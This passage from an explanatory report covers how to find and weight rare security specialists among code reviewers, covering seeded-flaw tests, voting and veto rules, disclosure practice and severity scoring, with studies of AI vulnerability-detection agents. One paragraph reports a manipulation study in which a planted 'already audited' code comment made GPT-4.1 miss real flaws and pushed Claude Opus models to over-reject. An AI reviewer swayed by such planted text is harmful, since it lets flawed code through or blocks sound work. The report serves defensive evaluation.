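The method would also need changes before a team could use it to find rare flaws. It first shuffles the labels of the possible answers so that one accuracy score can describe each model. That makes sense when a model chooses between Answer A and Answer B, whose order is arbitrary, but "flawed" and "sound" are not interchangeable, which is why a single score per reviewer failed in the earlier panel.

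### Testing reviewers on known flaws

A team can avoid many of these problems by hiding a few functions with known flaws, called seeded items, among the ordinary ones and seeing who flags them. Crowdsourcing companies use a similar technique called "gold questions". Char (2018) notes in *Inferring the ground truth through crowdsourcing* that such questions can also discourage careless work, because people know that someone will check their answers.

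Suppose a reviewer passes by flagging at least three of five seeded flaws. A specialist with a sensitivity of 80 percent passes 94 percent of the time, while a generalist with a sensitivity of 10 percent passes 0.9 percent of the time. If 5 out of 100 candidates are specialists, five or six people will pass on average, and roughly 85 percent of them will be specialists.

Relying on natural flaws would take much longer, because at a base rate of 2 percent a team would have to audit about 250 functions to find five flawed ones. The audit would also require people who can reliably recognize flaws, and those are the people the team is trying to find.

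Five seeded flaws are enough to separate very good reviewers from very poor ones but not to measure anyone precisely. A reviewer who catches four of the five could plausibly have a sensitivity from about 30 to 99 percent. With 50 flaws, a score of 80 percent would be accurate to within about 11 percentage points.

The test also needs sound functions, since a reviewer who flags everything would catch all five flaws. Suppose the team adds 20 sound functions and allows at most two false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly flags 2 percent of sound code would pass this part 99 percent of the time, while one who wrongly flags 30 percent would pass less than 4 percent of the time.

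The most useful sound functions are repaired copies of the flawed ones. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) use such pairs to test whether models can distinguish a vulnerable function from its repair. A reviewer who flags only the vulnerable version of the file-serving function has probably understood the flaw, while one who flags both versions may have learned only that file names are dangerous. Reviewers should see the two versions at different times so that comparing them does not reveal the answer.

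Overall accuracy is the wrong measure here, as it was for the panel. Ding and colleagues propose fixing a maximum false-alarm rate, such as 0.5 percent, and comparing how many flaws each model misses. This would also work for people who rate how suspicious each function looks, because the team could choose how high a rating counts as a flag.

### Turning test results into weights

Risk analysts have long used known answers to decide how much weight an expert should get. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts give a range for each unknown quantity, such as the failure rate of a valve. They also give ranges for seed questions whose answers the analyst knows. The model then scores two things:

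- **Calibration:** whether the true values fall inside an expert's ranges about as often as the expert said they would.
- **Information:** how narrow the ranges are.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off gets no weight. Both scores matter for security reviewers too. If 2 percent of functions are flawed, a generalist who gives every function a 2 percent chance of being flawed is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which ones are flawed.

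Contribution weighting is based on how much worse the group would do without a given person. Suppose the specialist gives a flawed function an 80 percent chance of being flawed and four generalists each give it 5 percent, so the average is 20 percent. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 for a flawed function and 0 for a sound one.

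| | Error with the specialist | Error without the specialist | Specialist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function is flawed | (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 | (1 − 0.05)² = 0.90 | +0.26 |
| The function is sound | (0 − 0.20)² = 0.04 | (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0025 | −0.04 |

A correct lone warning helps the group about seven times as much as a false one hurts it. The specialist therefore helps the group overall as long as more than one in eight lone warnings is correct, and in the panel 37 percent are. Contribution weighting suits rare expertise because a reviewer gets no credit for repeating what everyone else said, but it still requires knowing which functions were flawed.

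Recent evidence from language models supports learning weights from known results. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events such as a government shutdown. Two programs used 160 questions with known outcomes to learn how to combine the estimates. On 94 other questions, both beat every individual model and all the simple averages. A team may not need a complicated formula, because one program was a neural network, the other was close to a plain weighted sum, and they did about equally well. However, about half of these events happened, so the experiment did not test rare events.

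### How a test can mislead

**Skill varies by type of flaw.** In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, people's accuracy at labelling skin lesions varied greatly by lesion type. Chromium OS reviewers were also much better at catching dangerous function calls than access-control mistakes. A good score on SQL injection is therefore weak evidence of good judgment about access control. Each reviewer needs a separate weight for each type of flaw, and testing five types with five examples of each takes 25 seeded flaws.

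**Seeded flaws may be unrealistic.** A missing input check is easier to plant than a subtle mistake spread across several files, so the test may reward reviewers who spot simple flaws. A team can instead use real code from before a flaw was fixed, but reviewers may remember a well-known vulnerability. Douven found a similar problem with language models. The large commercial models seemed 35.8 percent better than the small ones, but the gap shrank to 8.9 percent on questions whose outcomes none of the models could have seen in training.

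Reviewers who know they are taking a security test may do much better than usual, because the test reminds them to look for flaws. The experiments by Braz and colleagues showed that people notice more flaws when someone asks about security. Test results are therefore useful for choosing whom to consult, but they are weaker evidence of which flaws a reviewer will notice unprompted.

**People miss more targets when targets are rare.** Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have observed it in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When most bags contain nothing dangerous, people stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing here". Code review is slower and less visual, so the effect may be smaller or larger there. But a test in which half the functions are flawed could easily overstate a reviewer's sensitivity in everyday work.

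Spreading five seeded flaws over about 250 ordinary functions would keep flaws rare. The reviewer has to read those functions anyway, and nobody has to audit them to score the reviewer on the five seeded flaws. However, the result takes longer to arrive, and the team has to remove the seeded flaws before anyone releases the code.

**The labels used to test reviewers may be wrong.** Ding and colleagues assessed collections of code used to train and test vulnerability detectors. For some collections they checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable themselves, and for others they used an earlier check. In six of the seven older collections, only 24 to 60 percent of the functions labelled vulnerable were. The seventh, which experts had labelled by hand, reached 94 percent. Most of the errors arose because programs had labelled every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although developers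 often tidy up harmless code at the same time.

An inaccurate answer key can make a specialist look incompetent. Suppose only a quarter of the functions that the key marks as flawed really are. The specialist would flag 80 percent of the flawed functions and 2 percent of the others, for an apparent sensitivity of 21.5 percent. The chance of passing the test by flagging at least three out of five would fall from 94 to 7 percent.

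For most of the collections, the check by Ding and colleagues also relied on a vote. Three people examined each function, and at least two had to agree that it was vulnerable. They had read the repair, the vulnerability report and any available discussion, so their task was much easier than finding the flaw unaided. If one was unsure, a senior security expert led a discussion before the final vote. Even so, two people who were wrong could outvote one who was confident and right. For seeded items, a working attack is a better basis for the answer key, because anyone can confirm that it succeeds on the flawed version and fails on the repaired one.

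### What happens when reviewers earn more for agreeing

Once a team has found its specialists, it needs them to report what they see. Some labelling projects decide whom to keep or how much to pay them by how often they agree with the others. This discourages careless answers, but it also gives specialists a strong reason not to flag problems that the others miss.

Suppose each member of the panel receives a bonus for matching the majority. The specialist is certain that a function is flawed:

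- If the specialist flags it, the majority agrees only when at least two generalists flag it too. The chance of a bonus is 5 percent.
- If the specialist stays silent, the majority almost always approves the function. The chance of a bonus is 99.6 percent.

If reviewers were paid for agreement, a specialist who wanted the money would approve the function instead of flagging it. The record would then show five approvals, and no later analysis of the votes could recover the warning. Paying for agreement would also spoil the methods that look for patterns in the answers, because specialists would learn to answer like generalists.

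Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that try to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Prelec and colleagues recommend one called the Bayesian truth serum. Reviewers earn points for predicting the group's votes accurately, and more points if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share. In the file-serving example, it works out roughly like this:

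```
flagged:  ln(20% / 5%)  = +1.39
approved: ln(80% / 95%) = -0.17
```

The specialist now gains by speaking up. The rule also discourages false flags in a very large crowd, where flagging a sound function loses points because it gets slightly fewer flags than people predicted.

The protection disappears in a panel of five, where one person's flag makes up 20 percent of the vote. A reviewer could falsely flag any function and collect the reward for a surprising answer. Excluding the reviewer's own vote would not help, because the specialist's lone flag would then have no support and receive the worst possible score.

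Peer prediction also cannot distinguish a shared discovery from a shared mistake. If many reviewers wrongly flag Flask's safe file-serving routine and the others don't expect them to, the reviewers who flagged it still earn the bonus. In two of the state-capital experiments, Prelec and colleagues gave prizes for matching the known answers and for predicting the group's votes well, so the success of surprisingly popular voting there is not evidence that truth-serum payments work when nobody knows the answer.

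Where someone can check a flag, paying for confirmed flaws is simpler. The specialist who noticed `../` would earn the bonus once the attack worked, regardless of how the others had voted. A reviewer who flagged everything would gain little if each failed flag carried a small penalty. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, build reputations in a similar way. For flaws that are hard to demonstrate, the team could instead pay reviewers according to their results on seeded items, so that their income never depends on how many colleagues noticed the same flaw.

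## Should one flag be enough to stop or delay a decision?

One reviewer's flag is often enough to justify checking a function, because the harm from a missed flaw usually far outweighs the time a check takes. It is seldom enough to justify rejecting the code outright. Both answers assume that the reviewer flags flawed code much more often than sound code, which some AI reviewers don't do.

### How likely must a flaw be to justify a check?

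Let *p* be the probability that an item is flawed, *c* the loss from a needless check and *m* the loss from a missed flaw. Suppose for now that a check finds every flaw.

- If the team checks the item, it wastes *c* whenever the item is sound. The average loss is (1 − *p*) × *c*.
- If the team doesn't check, it loses *m* whenever the item is flawed. The average loss is *p* × *m*.

Checking is the better choice when the second loss is larger:

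```
p × m > (1 - p) × c
p × (c + m) > c
p > c / (c + m)
```

If missing a flaw is 20 times as bad as a needless check, the team should check a function when its chance of a flaw is above 1/21, or 4.8 percent. In the earlier panel of one specialist and four generalists, a lone flag from the specialist means a 37 percent chance of a flaw, well above the threshold. A lone flag from a generalist means a 1.6 percent chance, which is too low to justify a check. It is below the 2 percent base rate because the specialist's silence offsets the flag and the other three generalists' silence lowers the probability a little further. If two generalists flag a function and nobody else does, the chance is 8 percent, and the team should check.

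A less reliable check raises the threshold. If it finds only half of the flaws, it prevents only half of the loss, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1 percent. The specialist's flag still exceeds it, but the two generalists' flags no longer do.

The threshold depends heavily on *m*, which is hard to estimate. Path traversal on a public server could expose every customer's data. In a script that only its author runs, missing the flaw might be no worse than having to check for it. The threshold would then be 50 percent, and even the specialist's flag would not meet it.

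### Delaying a decision and rejecting the code

A team that delays a flagged function for a check can still approve it afterwards, but a team that rejects it outright loses a sound function whenever the flag is wrong.

Suppose a check carries a loss of 1 whether or not it finds a flaw, missing a flaw carries a loss of 20, and rejecting a sound function carries a loss of 10. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, approving without a check has an average loss of 20*p*, which is less than 1 when *p* is below 5 percent. Rejecting without a check has an average loss of 10 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 1 when *p* is above 90 percent. Between 5 and 90 percent, the team should check. This range includes a flag from the specialist alone, which puts the chance at 37 percent, and a flag from the specialist and one generalist, which puts it at 76 percent. If a second generalist also flags the function, the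 chance reaches about 95 percent, and the team could send the function back without a check.

Some projects have separate rules for delaying code and blocking it. One Apache Software Foundation (2020) project ratified rules that let a committer, a person trusted to change the project's code, delay new code by asking for reasonable time to review it. To block the code, a committer must vote against it and give clear, reasonable technical grounds. A committer who only suspects a problem can therefore get time to investigate.

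Delay can also be dangerous. If Function A is already running on a public website and Function B is meant to replace it, a mistaken flag on B means A keeps exposing the server's files while the team checks. Then *c* includes the harm from leaving the old flaw in place and may be larger than *m*.

### Letting any flag trigger a check

Under the union rule, any one flag triggers a check. A flawed function is missed only if the specialist and all four generalists miss it, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.90⁴, or 13 percent, so the rule catches 87 percent of flawed functions. A sound function avoids a check only if none of the five reviewers flags it, which happens 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent, of the time. The other 9.6 percent of sound functions are checked needlessly.

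The table compares several rules on 10,000 functions. Each needless check counts as 1 unit and each missed flaw as 20. We assume that a check finds every flaw in the function being checked.

| Which functions the team checks | Flawed, out of 200 | Sound, out of 9,800 | Total cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Those flagged by a majority | 9 | 1 | 3,830 |
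| Those flagged by anyone | 174 | 942 | 1,470 |
| Those flagged by the specialist | 160 | 196 | 1,000 |
| Those flagged by the specialist or at least two generalists | 162 | 218 | 980 |

Only about one in six functions that the union rule sends for checking is flawed, but the rule costs less than half as much as waiting for a majority. The last rule costs even less because it ignores lone flags from generalists. Checking those too would find 12 more flaws but add 723 needless checks, or 62 per flaw. This is worthwhile only if a missed flaw costs more than 62 times as much as a needless check.

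Each new reviewer also adds false alarms. With eight generalists instead of four, the union rule would catch 91 percent of flaws but flag 17 percent of sound functions.

The rule works better when reviewers examine different evidence. In *CLASP*, Trad and Chehab (2025) had three AI agents look for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords and other details. One agent examined the web address, one a screenshot and one the page's HTML. They tested the agents on 2,126 sites, about half of them phishing.

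| Rule | Phishing sites caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least two agents flag the site | 56% | 97% |
| One agent flags the site | 85% | 81% |

These figures imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 2 to 18 percent. If only 2 percent of the sites had been phishing, about one warning in 11 (9 percent) would have been correct under the one-flag rule, which is still above a threshold of 4.8 percent. The rule also required running fewer agents, because the system stopped as soon as one raised a flag.

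The people who check the flags may become less careful if most turn out to be false. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related problem, consent fatigue, among people whose AI agents repeatedly ask for permission. The paper does not measure it, and approving permissions differs from checking code. But even mild fatigue would matter. The last rule in the table sends checkers only a third as many functions as the union rule does. If tired checkers overlooked more than 7 percent of the flawed functions sent to them under the union rule, that rule would find fewer flaws than the last rule would with fully alert checkers.

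### Four AI agents that could not recognise a repair

A system can catch most flaws and still raise flags that are not worth checking. MultiVer uses four AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in a function and originally combined their answers with the union rule. The first version of its paper reported that the system caught 82.7 percent of vulnerable functions, slightly more than the panel's specialist. *Recall Without Discrimination* (Rajan, 2026), the retitled latest version, adds a harder test, in which the system had to judge 100 vulnerable Python functions and 102 repaired ones. Rajan ran this test three times.

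| Rule | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 82.7% | 85.0% | 0.827 / 0.850 = 0.97 |
| Weighted vote | 37.7% | 35.3% | 0.377 / 0.353 = 1.07 |

Both likelihood ratios are close to 1, so a flag from either rule carries almost no information. With a base rate of 2 percent, a flag from the union rule would lower the probability of a flaw to 1.95 percent, and a flag from the weighted vote would raise it to 2.1 percent. A flag from the panel's specialist has a likelihood ratio of 40.

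Weighting the agents differently would not solve the problem, because Rajan found no significant association between any of the four agents' flags and whether the function was vulnerable. Changing the voting rule mostly changed how many functions the system flagged, and the flag rates for vulnerable and repaired code rose and fell together. The original test contained only vulnerable functions, so false alarms on repaired code did not show up.

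MultiVer correctly judged both versions in only 2.0 percent of pairs. Guessing independently on each version, with the same overall rates, would have got both right in about 12 percent. MultiVer did worse because it nearly always gave both versions the same verdict. The agents were probably reacting to something the repair left in place, such as a call that opens a file, without working out whether the new check made it safe.

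Repaired functions are harder to recognise as sound than most other code. MultiVer might flag a smaller share of functions that only add numbers or format dates. If so, its flags could still help a team decide where to look. But a reviewer that cannot tell flawed code from the repaired version is little help in choosing between Function A and Function B.

Rajan also tested seven language models one at a time. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did clearly better than chance, and their answers often cited the published vulnerability or its fix, so they may have remembered some of the code. Comparing the two versions side by side was easier. Three Claude 5.5 models picked the vulnerable one 89 to 96 percent of the time. But always picking the shorter version would have been right 82 percent of the time, since fixes usually add code.

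A correct minority flag can be less impressive than it looks. Zibaeirad (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, asked ten older models about flaws in Linux, including one that let a damaged folder keep the processor busy. Only two models called the code vulnerable, so a rule that required six votes missed the flaw. Both models also called the repaired code vulnerable, so their correct flags may not justify giving them more weight.

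### Adding a step that checks the flags

In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, Wang (2026) tested a system in which one model reviews the flags raised by others. Three agents based on DeepSeek-V3 read each function. One looked at how data moves through it, another compared it with known types of flaw, and the third considered unusual inputs. A smaller model from a different company then read the code and all three reports, looked for unsupported claims and gave a final verdict.

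The test used 132 vulnerable functions and 130 repaired ones from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of artificial examples. Every version of the system flagged all 132 vulnerable functions.

| System | Repaired functions flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.5% | 1.23 |
| Majority of three agents | 91.5% | 1.09 |
| Three agents and the verifier | 60.0% | 1.67 |

The extra agents increased false alarms, but the verifier removed 41 of the 119 that the majority had raised. Even so, with a base rate of 2 percent, a flag from the full system would mean only a 3.3 percent chance of a flaw, still below the 4.8 percent threshold.

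The system's clearances are more useful than its flags. It cleared 40 percent of the repaired functions and none of the vulnerable ones, so a team that would otherwise check every function could skip those. The team would first need to test the system on their own code, because real vulnerabilities are, as Wang notes, more complex than the artificial ones.

The result also varied by type of flaw. The full system wrongly flagged only one of nine repairs for null-pointer errors, which occur when a program uses a memory address that points to nothing. These repairs add a visible check. The system wrongly flagged all seven repairs for programs that used memory after releasing it, a kind of flaw that Chromium OS reviewers also usually missed.

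This verifier read code and reports but ran nothing. *VulAgent*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, describes a system that treats each suspicion as a hypothesis, considers how an attacker might trigger the flaw, and then searches the rest of the project for evidence. Running the attack would provide even stronger evidence, and people who report vulnerabilities often supply a proof of concept for that purpose.

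### A veto that needs a reason

Some groups let one objection stop a decision if the objector gives a reason. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, describes such a rule for code changes. A change normally needs three votes in favour and none against. A single vote against from a qualified voter is a veto, which the voter can withdraw but nobody can override. The veto is valid only if the voter gives a technical justification, and one of the foundation's examples is that the change opens "a security exposure".

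Under this rule, the fifth reviewer could block Function A by explaining what happens when someone enters `../`. A reviewer who just preferred shorter code could not cast a valid veto. The foundation suggests a vote of −0.5 for people who dislike an idea but cannot justify their objection rationally.

Releases, however, cannot be vetoed. They need at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against. The foundation expects that a community will generally cancel the vote if someone identifies a serious problem, but the release manager usually makes the final decision. A specialist who could have stopped a path traversal flaw alone before the code went in therefore has to persuade someone else if they notice it just before a release.

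Projects also differ in who decides whether a reason is valid. Apache Flink, a data stream processing project, lets anyone with a binding vote confirm that a challenged veto is valid, even if they disagree with it. The Apache Software Foundation's *PMC Voting Procedures*, an older set of rules for one project, lets the chair declare a no vote invalid if the reason for it is invalid.

Flink also limits where vetoes apply. If someone votes against an ordinary code change, the change can still go in with three votes in favour, as long as they outnumber the votes against. Only a major change needs full consensus. Under these rules, the fifth reviewer could lose a vote on Function A despite giving a good reason, because a flaw of one or two lines is unlikely to count as a major change.

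### Objections that the group must answer

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, makes decisions by what it calls rough consensus. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282) that the group has to address every technical objection but doesn't have to accept it. The chair decides whether the group has considered an objection properly, and anyone who disagrees can appeal.

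In one of Resnick's examples, about 100 people support a new protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data). A few object that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. If nobody answers their objection, there is no consensus, even if 100 people reply that the document is ready. The group may not ignore the problem, but it may go ahead after deciding, for good reasons, that the problem is not serious enough to stop the work.

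The reply "it works when I try it" would not answer the fifth reviewer's objection to Function A. "Our server removes `../` before the function receives the name" would answer it if true, and the reviewer could test that claim.

Two other parts of Resnick's account would help lone specialists. An objection remains open if the person who raised it gives up because arguing is too tiring, since they have not agreed. It also remains open if that person disappears.

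Under this rule, objectors can lose even when they outnumber supporters, if the group has already answered their objection. Resnick imagines someone who loses a technical argument and recruits 100 colleagues to repeat the demand. The chair asks whether they have new information, and nobody replies. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the original plan, although only about five people have actively supported it. Resnick calls this the most controversial part of the idea because it relies heavily on the chair's judgment.

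A recent dispute over a document about TLS, the protocol that protects most web connections, shows how difficult that judgment can be. The document describes how TLS can agree on encryption keys using only ML-KEM, a method meant to withstand quantum computers. A hybrid version combines ML-KEM with an older method, so recorded conversations stay secret if either one fails. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that several cryptographers opposed publication, largely because using ML-KEM alone would remove this second layer of protection. None of them claimed that anyone had broken ML-KEM.

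In 2025, in response to an appeal, the committee that approves IETF standards ordered an evaluation of whether the chairs had properly declared rough consensus to take up the document (IESG, 2025). The Internet Architecture Board denied a later appeal. In a clarification reposted under the title *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the board explained that it had not found the chairs' decision to be outside their discretion. Whether the chairs acted within their discretion is a narrower question than whether the objectors were right about the risk.

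The working group's first attempt to approve the finished document ended in December 2025 without consensus. After a third attempt in July 2026, a chair declared rough consensus, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. The chairs declined to explain in more detail how they had weighed the responses. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) then invited final comments until August 13.

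Ivezic, who runs a consulting firm in this field, thinks the outcome is defensible but criticises the lack of a record showing why the chairs thought the main objections had been answered. The objection was also harder to settle than a flag on Function A. No test today can show whether someone will break ML-KEM in 20 years, so the group had to decide how much risk to accept. Written reasons matter especially in such cases, because without them an objector cannot tell whether the objection was answered or just outvoted.

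### Obstruction and deliberate false flags

Under a strict veto, one stubborn person can stop good code. A reviewer who believes that Flask's safe file-serving routine is dangerous can give a technical reason, and the veto may count as valid even though the reason is wrong. The others can run the attack and show that it fails, but under the foundation's general rule, only the objector can withdraw the veto. Rough consensus avoids this by letting the chair move on once the group has answered the objection, but the chair may mistake a popular answer for an adequate one.

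The cost threshold can also be abused. Anyone who wants a check can claim that a missed flaw would be catastrophic, which makes *m* very large and the threshold very low. A team can guard against this by agreeing on rough costs for each type of system before anyone raises a flag.

Some people may raise false flags on purpose, perhaps to hold up a rival's work or to delay a repair while they exploit the flaw. If a flag only triggers a check, each false one wastes a limited amount of time. Keeping a record of past flags also helps. If a missed flaw is 20 times as bad as a needless check, a lone flag from the panel's specialist is worth checking as long as the specialist wrongly flags no more than about 23 percent of sound functions. Above that rate, the team could ask for a demonstration of the flaw first.

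A good record doesn't protect against someone who behaves honestly for years and then lies about one urgent repair. A time limit on the delay would reduce the damage. If attackers are already using a flaw, the team might release the repair at once and check it afterwards, provided the change is easy to undo.

Attackers can manipulate AI reviewers through the code itself. Rajan added a comment, like one an attacker might write, claiming that someone had already audited the function. GPT-4.1 then flagged 57 percent of vulnerable functions, down from 74 percent, and approved more of the repaired ones. Claude Opus models instead rejected more code. The same comment could therefore make one model miss a real flaw and another raise false alarms. Removing comments before the review would prevent this trick, but it would also remove honest explanations of why unusual code is safe.

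## How does vulnerability disclosure treat a lone report?

When someone reports a flaw in a company's software, the company is supposed to check the report, however few people noticed the flaw. Thousands of people may have used Function A without complaint, but that doesn't count against one person who sends in a working attack. People still have to judge how serious the flaw is, and they may overlook a correct warning at that stage, especially if nobody can show that the flaw has done any harm.

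### One report from start to finish

Security professionals call the procedure coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. Its *CVD Guide* describes the procedure as gathering information from people who find flaws, sharing it with those who need it, and telling the public about the flaws and their remedies.

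Two international standards describe the company's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers its dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers its internal work on each report. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* adapts ISO/IEC 30111 into six phases. Suppose the fifth reviewer finds Function A in another company's product:

1. **Discovery.** The reviewer notices that the file name can contain `../`.
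2. **Reporting.** The reviewer privately sends the company the exact request and the file that came back. The company acknowledges the report.
3. **Validation and prioritization.** An analyst sends the same request to a test copy of the product. If the password file comes back, the report is valid, and the analyst decides how urgent it is.
4. **Remediation.** Developers replace Function A with Function B and check that the request now fails.
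5. **Public awareness.** The company publishes an advisory, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.
6. **Deployment.** The product's users install the new version.

The proof of concept in step 2 largely replaces a vote, because an analyst who has never heard of path traversal can still see the password file on the screen. CERT/CC notes that each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently, which is easy if the report contains a request that anyone can send.

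The company also has to assign someone to answer reports, whereas the other four reviewers in the vote on Function A didn't have to answer the fifth.

If the company does nothing, the reporter can publish. Many reporters set a deadline in advance. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero allows 90. When a team ignores a flag in a vote, Function A stays in place and everyone forgets the warning, but if a company ignores a report past its deadline, its customers learn about the flaw and ask why it is still there. Attackers learn about it too, so publishing before there is a fix can harm the people the reporter wanted to protect.

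Someone who reports a vulnerability and gets no answer, or a bad one, can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The coordinator usually can't force the company to fix the flaw, but it can contact the company again, involve other companies whose products have the same flaw, and publish its own advisory.

### When the two sides cannot agree

Even after a working demonstration, a company may dispute that the result is a vulnerability, arguing that the program is meant to behave that way or that no attacker could benefit. If the disagreement continues, the entry can stay in the CVE catalogue, marked "disputed".

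One such entry, CVE-2020-19909, describes a bug in the command-line tool curl. If a user tells curl to wait more than three weeks before retrying a failed transfer, the delay becomes a number too large for the program to store. The bug was real, but curl's developers saw no security problem in it and wanted the entry withdrawn. The US National Vulnerability Database first gave it a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and later lowered this to 3.3. The entry stayed in the catalogue, marked as disputed.

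This preserves more information than a majority label would, because a reader can see both the claim and the objection. But a company that sorts thousands of entries by severity may never read the objection.

### How serious is it?

Companies use severity scores to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The most common system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), combines eight judgments into a score from 0 to 10. The table applies version 3.1 to Function A.

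| Judgment about Function A | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the network can attack, and the loss of confidentiality is high | 7.5 | High |
| An attacker needs access to the computer itself, and the loss is high | 6.2 | Medium |
| Anyone on the network can attack, but the loss is low | 5.3 | Medium |

Even if all three analysts watched the same attack succeed, they might disagree about how much the server's files reveal or how people will run the product.

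Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested how consistently people make these judgments. They recruited 196 people who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each person rated four of eight written descriptions of real security problems, and the researchers compared the answers with the official guidance.

One question was whether an attack comes through the network or is local to the victim's computer. For a Chrome browser flaw, about 70 percent chose "network", which matches the guidance, and 30 percent chose "local". For an Adobe Acrobat flaw triggered by a malicious document, about 60 percent correctly chose "local" and 40 percent chose "network". On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the two results scored 0.33 and 0.21, which the researchers class as poor. The confusion is understandable, since a malicious document may arrive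 by email but do damage only when someone opens it.

Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. When 59 of them rated the same problems again nine months later, 68 percent gave different severity ratings. Each person rated several problems, so the share of individual ratings that changed could be much lower.

Wunder and colleagues chose judgments that experienced users had called difficult, so scores for other flaws may be more consistent. But the flaws were common types, including the top three in MITRE's 2022 list of dangerous weaknesses. More training may not solve the problem, because the wording of CVSS explained mistakes better than participants' experience or knowledge of its documents. Although 85 percent of participants found CVSS inconsistent, 80 percent still considered it useful.

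Participants reported that an evaluation usually involves about ten people. A company can therefore confirm a lone report by running the attack but still delay the repair until next year because most of the ten thought the flaw was minor.

### A possible back door that stayed for years

Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating random numbers, which encryption programs need for their secret keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a 2006 standard. Its design used two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. In simplified form, it worked like this, where *s* is the generator's secret state:

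```
output     = s × Q
next state = s × P

If P = d × Q, then:
d × output = d × s × Q = s × P = next state
```

Anyone who knows *d* can turn one output into the next secret state and predict every later number. Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* is practically impossible, but someone who picks *d* first and uses it to calculate one point from the other already knows it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and also helps protect US government systems, had supplied *P* and *Q*.

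Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace who knew about this from emails, drafts and patent filings.

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | John Kelsey of NIST | Asked where *Q* came from, and learned that NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing it |
| January 2005 | Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the company Certicom | Had discovered the attack, but apparently did not tell the standards committee |
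| 2005 | Niels Ferguson of Microsoft | Reported the attack to the committee, by Kelsey's account |
| March to May 2006 | Three academic researchers | Showed in two papers that the numbers were not random enough |
| June 2006 | NIST | Published the standard with Dual_EC_DRBG in it |
| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson | Described the possible back door at a public conference |
| Late 2007 | NIST | Declined to withdraw the method |
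| September 2013 | Newspapers | Reported on leaked NSA documents about weakening encryption standards |
| April 2014 | NIST | Removed the method |

The NSA knew of the attack by 2005, according to Project Bullrun's *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow*. Certicom's patent application, which included examples of the attack, became public in July 2006, a month after the standard did.

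Shumow and Ferguson had shown that whoever chose the points could have kept secret numbers that work as a key, but they could not show that anyone had. NIST relied on this lack of proof in its 2007 reply, which said there was "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, observe that NIST had asked whether someone had corrupted the method when it should have asked whether someone could.

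NIST could easily have addressed the second question by generating a new *Q* through a public procedure that left nobody with a secret number. NSA argued that existing devices already used its points and needed official approval. The standard let other users generate their own points, but Kelsey (2015) reports in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that nobody seems to have done so.

Most cryptographers considered the method dead by the end of 2007. Yet in 2013 dozens of commercial software libraries included it, and one from RSA Security used it by default. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues) later found that a determined attacker who knew the secret could decrypt web traffic.

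Kelsey gives four reasons for the failure: NIST relied on NSA for expertise it lacked, the editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism, the method had a champion on that committee, and NIST kept poor records. The reliance on NSA is a warning for any system that gives specialists more weight. A test of skill would have given NSA's opinion a high weight because it had some of the best experts on the subject, but NSA also had the strongest reason to keep the method unchanged.

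NIST has since promised to respond publicly to every public comment, name NSA staff as authors when they write part of a document, and accept comments after the official deadline. Kelsey doubts these rules are enough without more independent experts at NIST.

### An attack that ended a candidate in a day

HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers while staying small and fast. In May 2026 it became one of nine candidates to reach the third round of a NIST competition (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). By then experts had reviewed it for two years.

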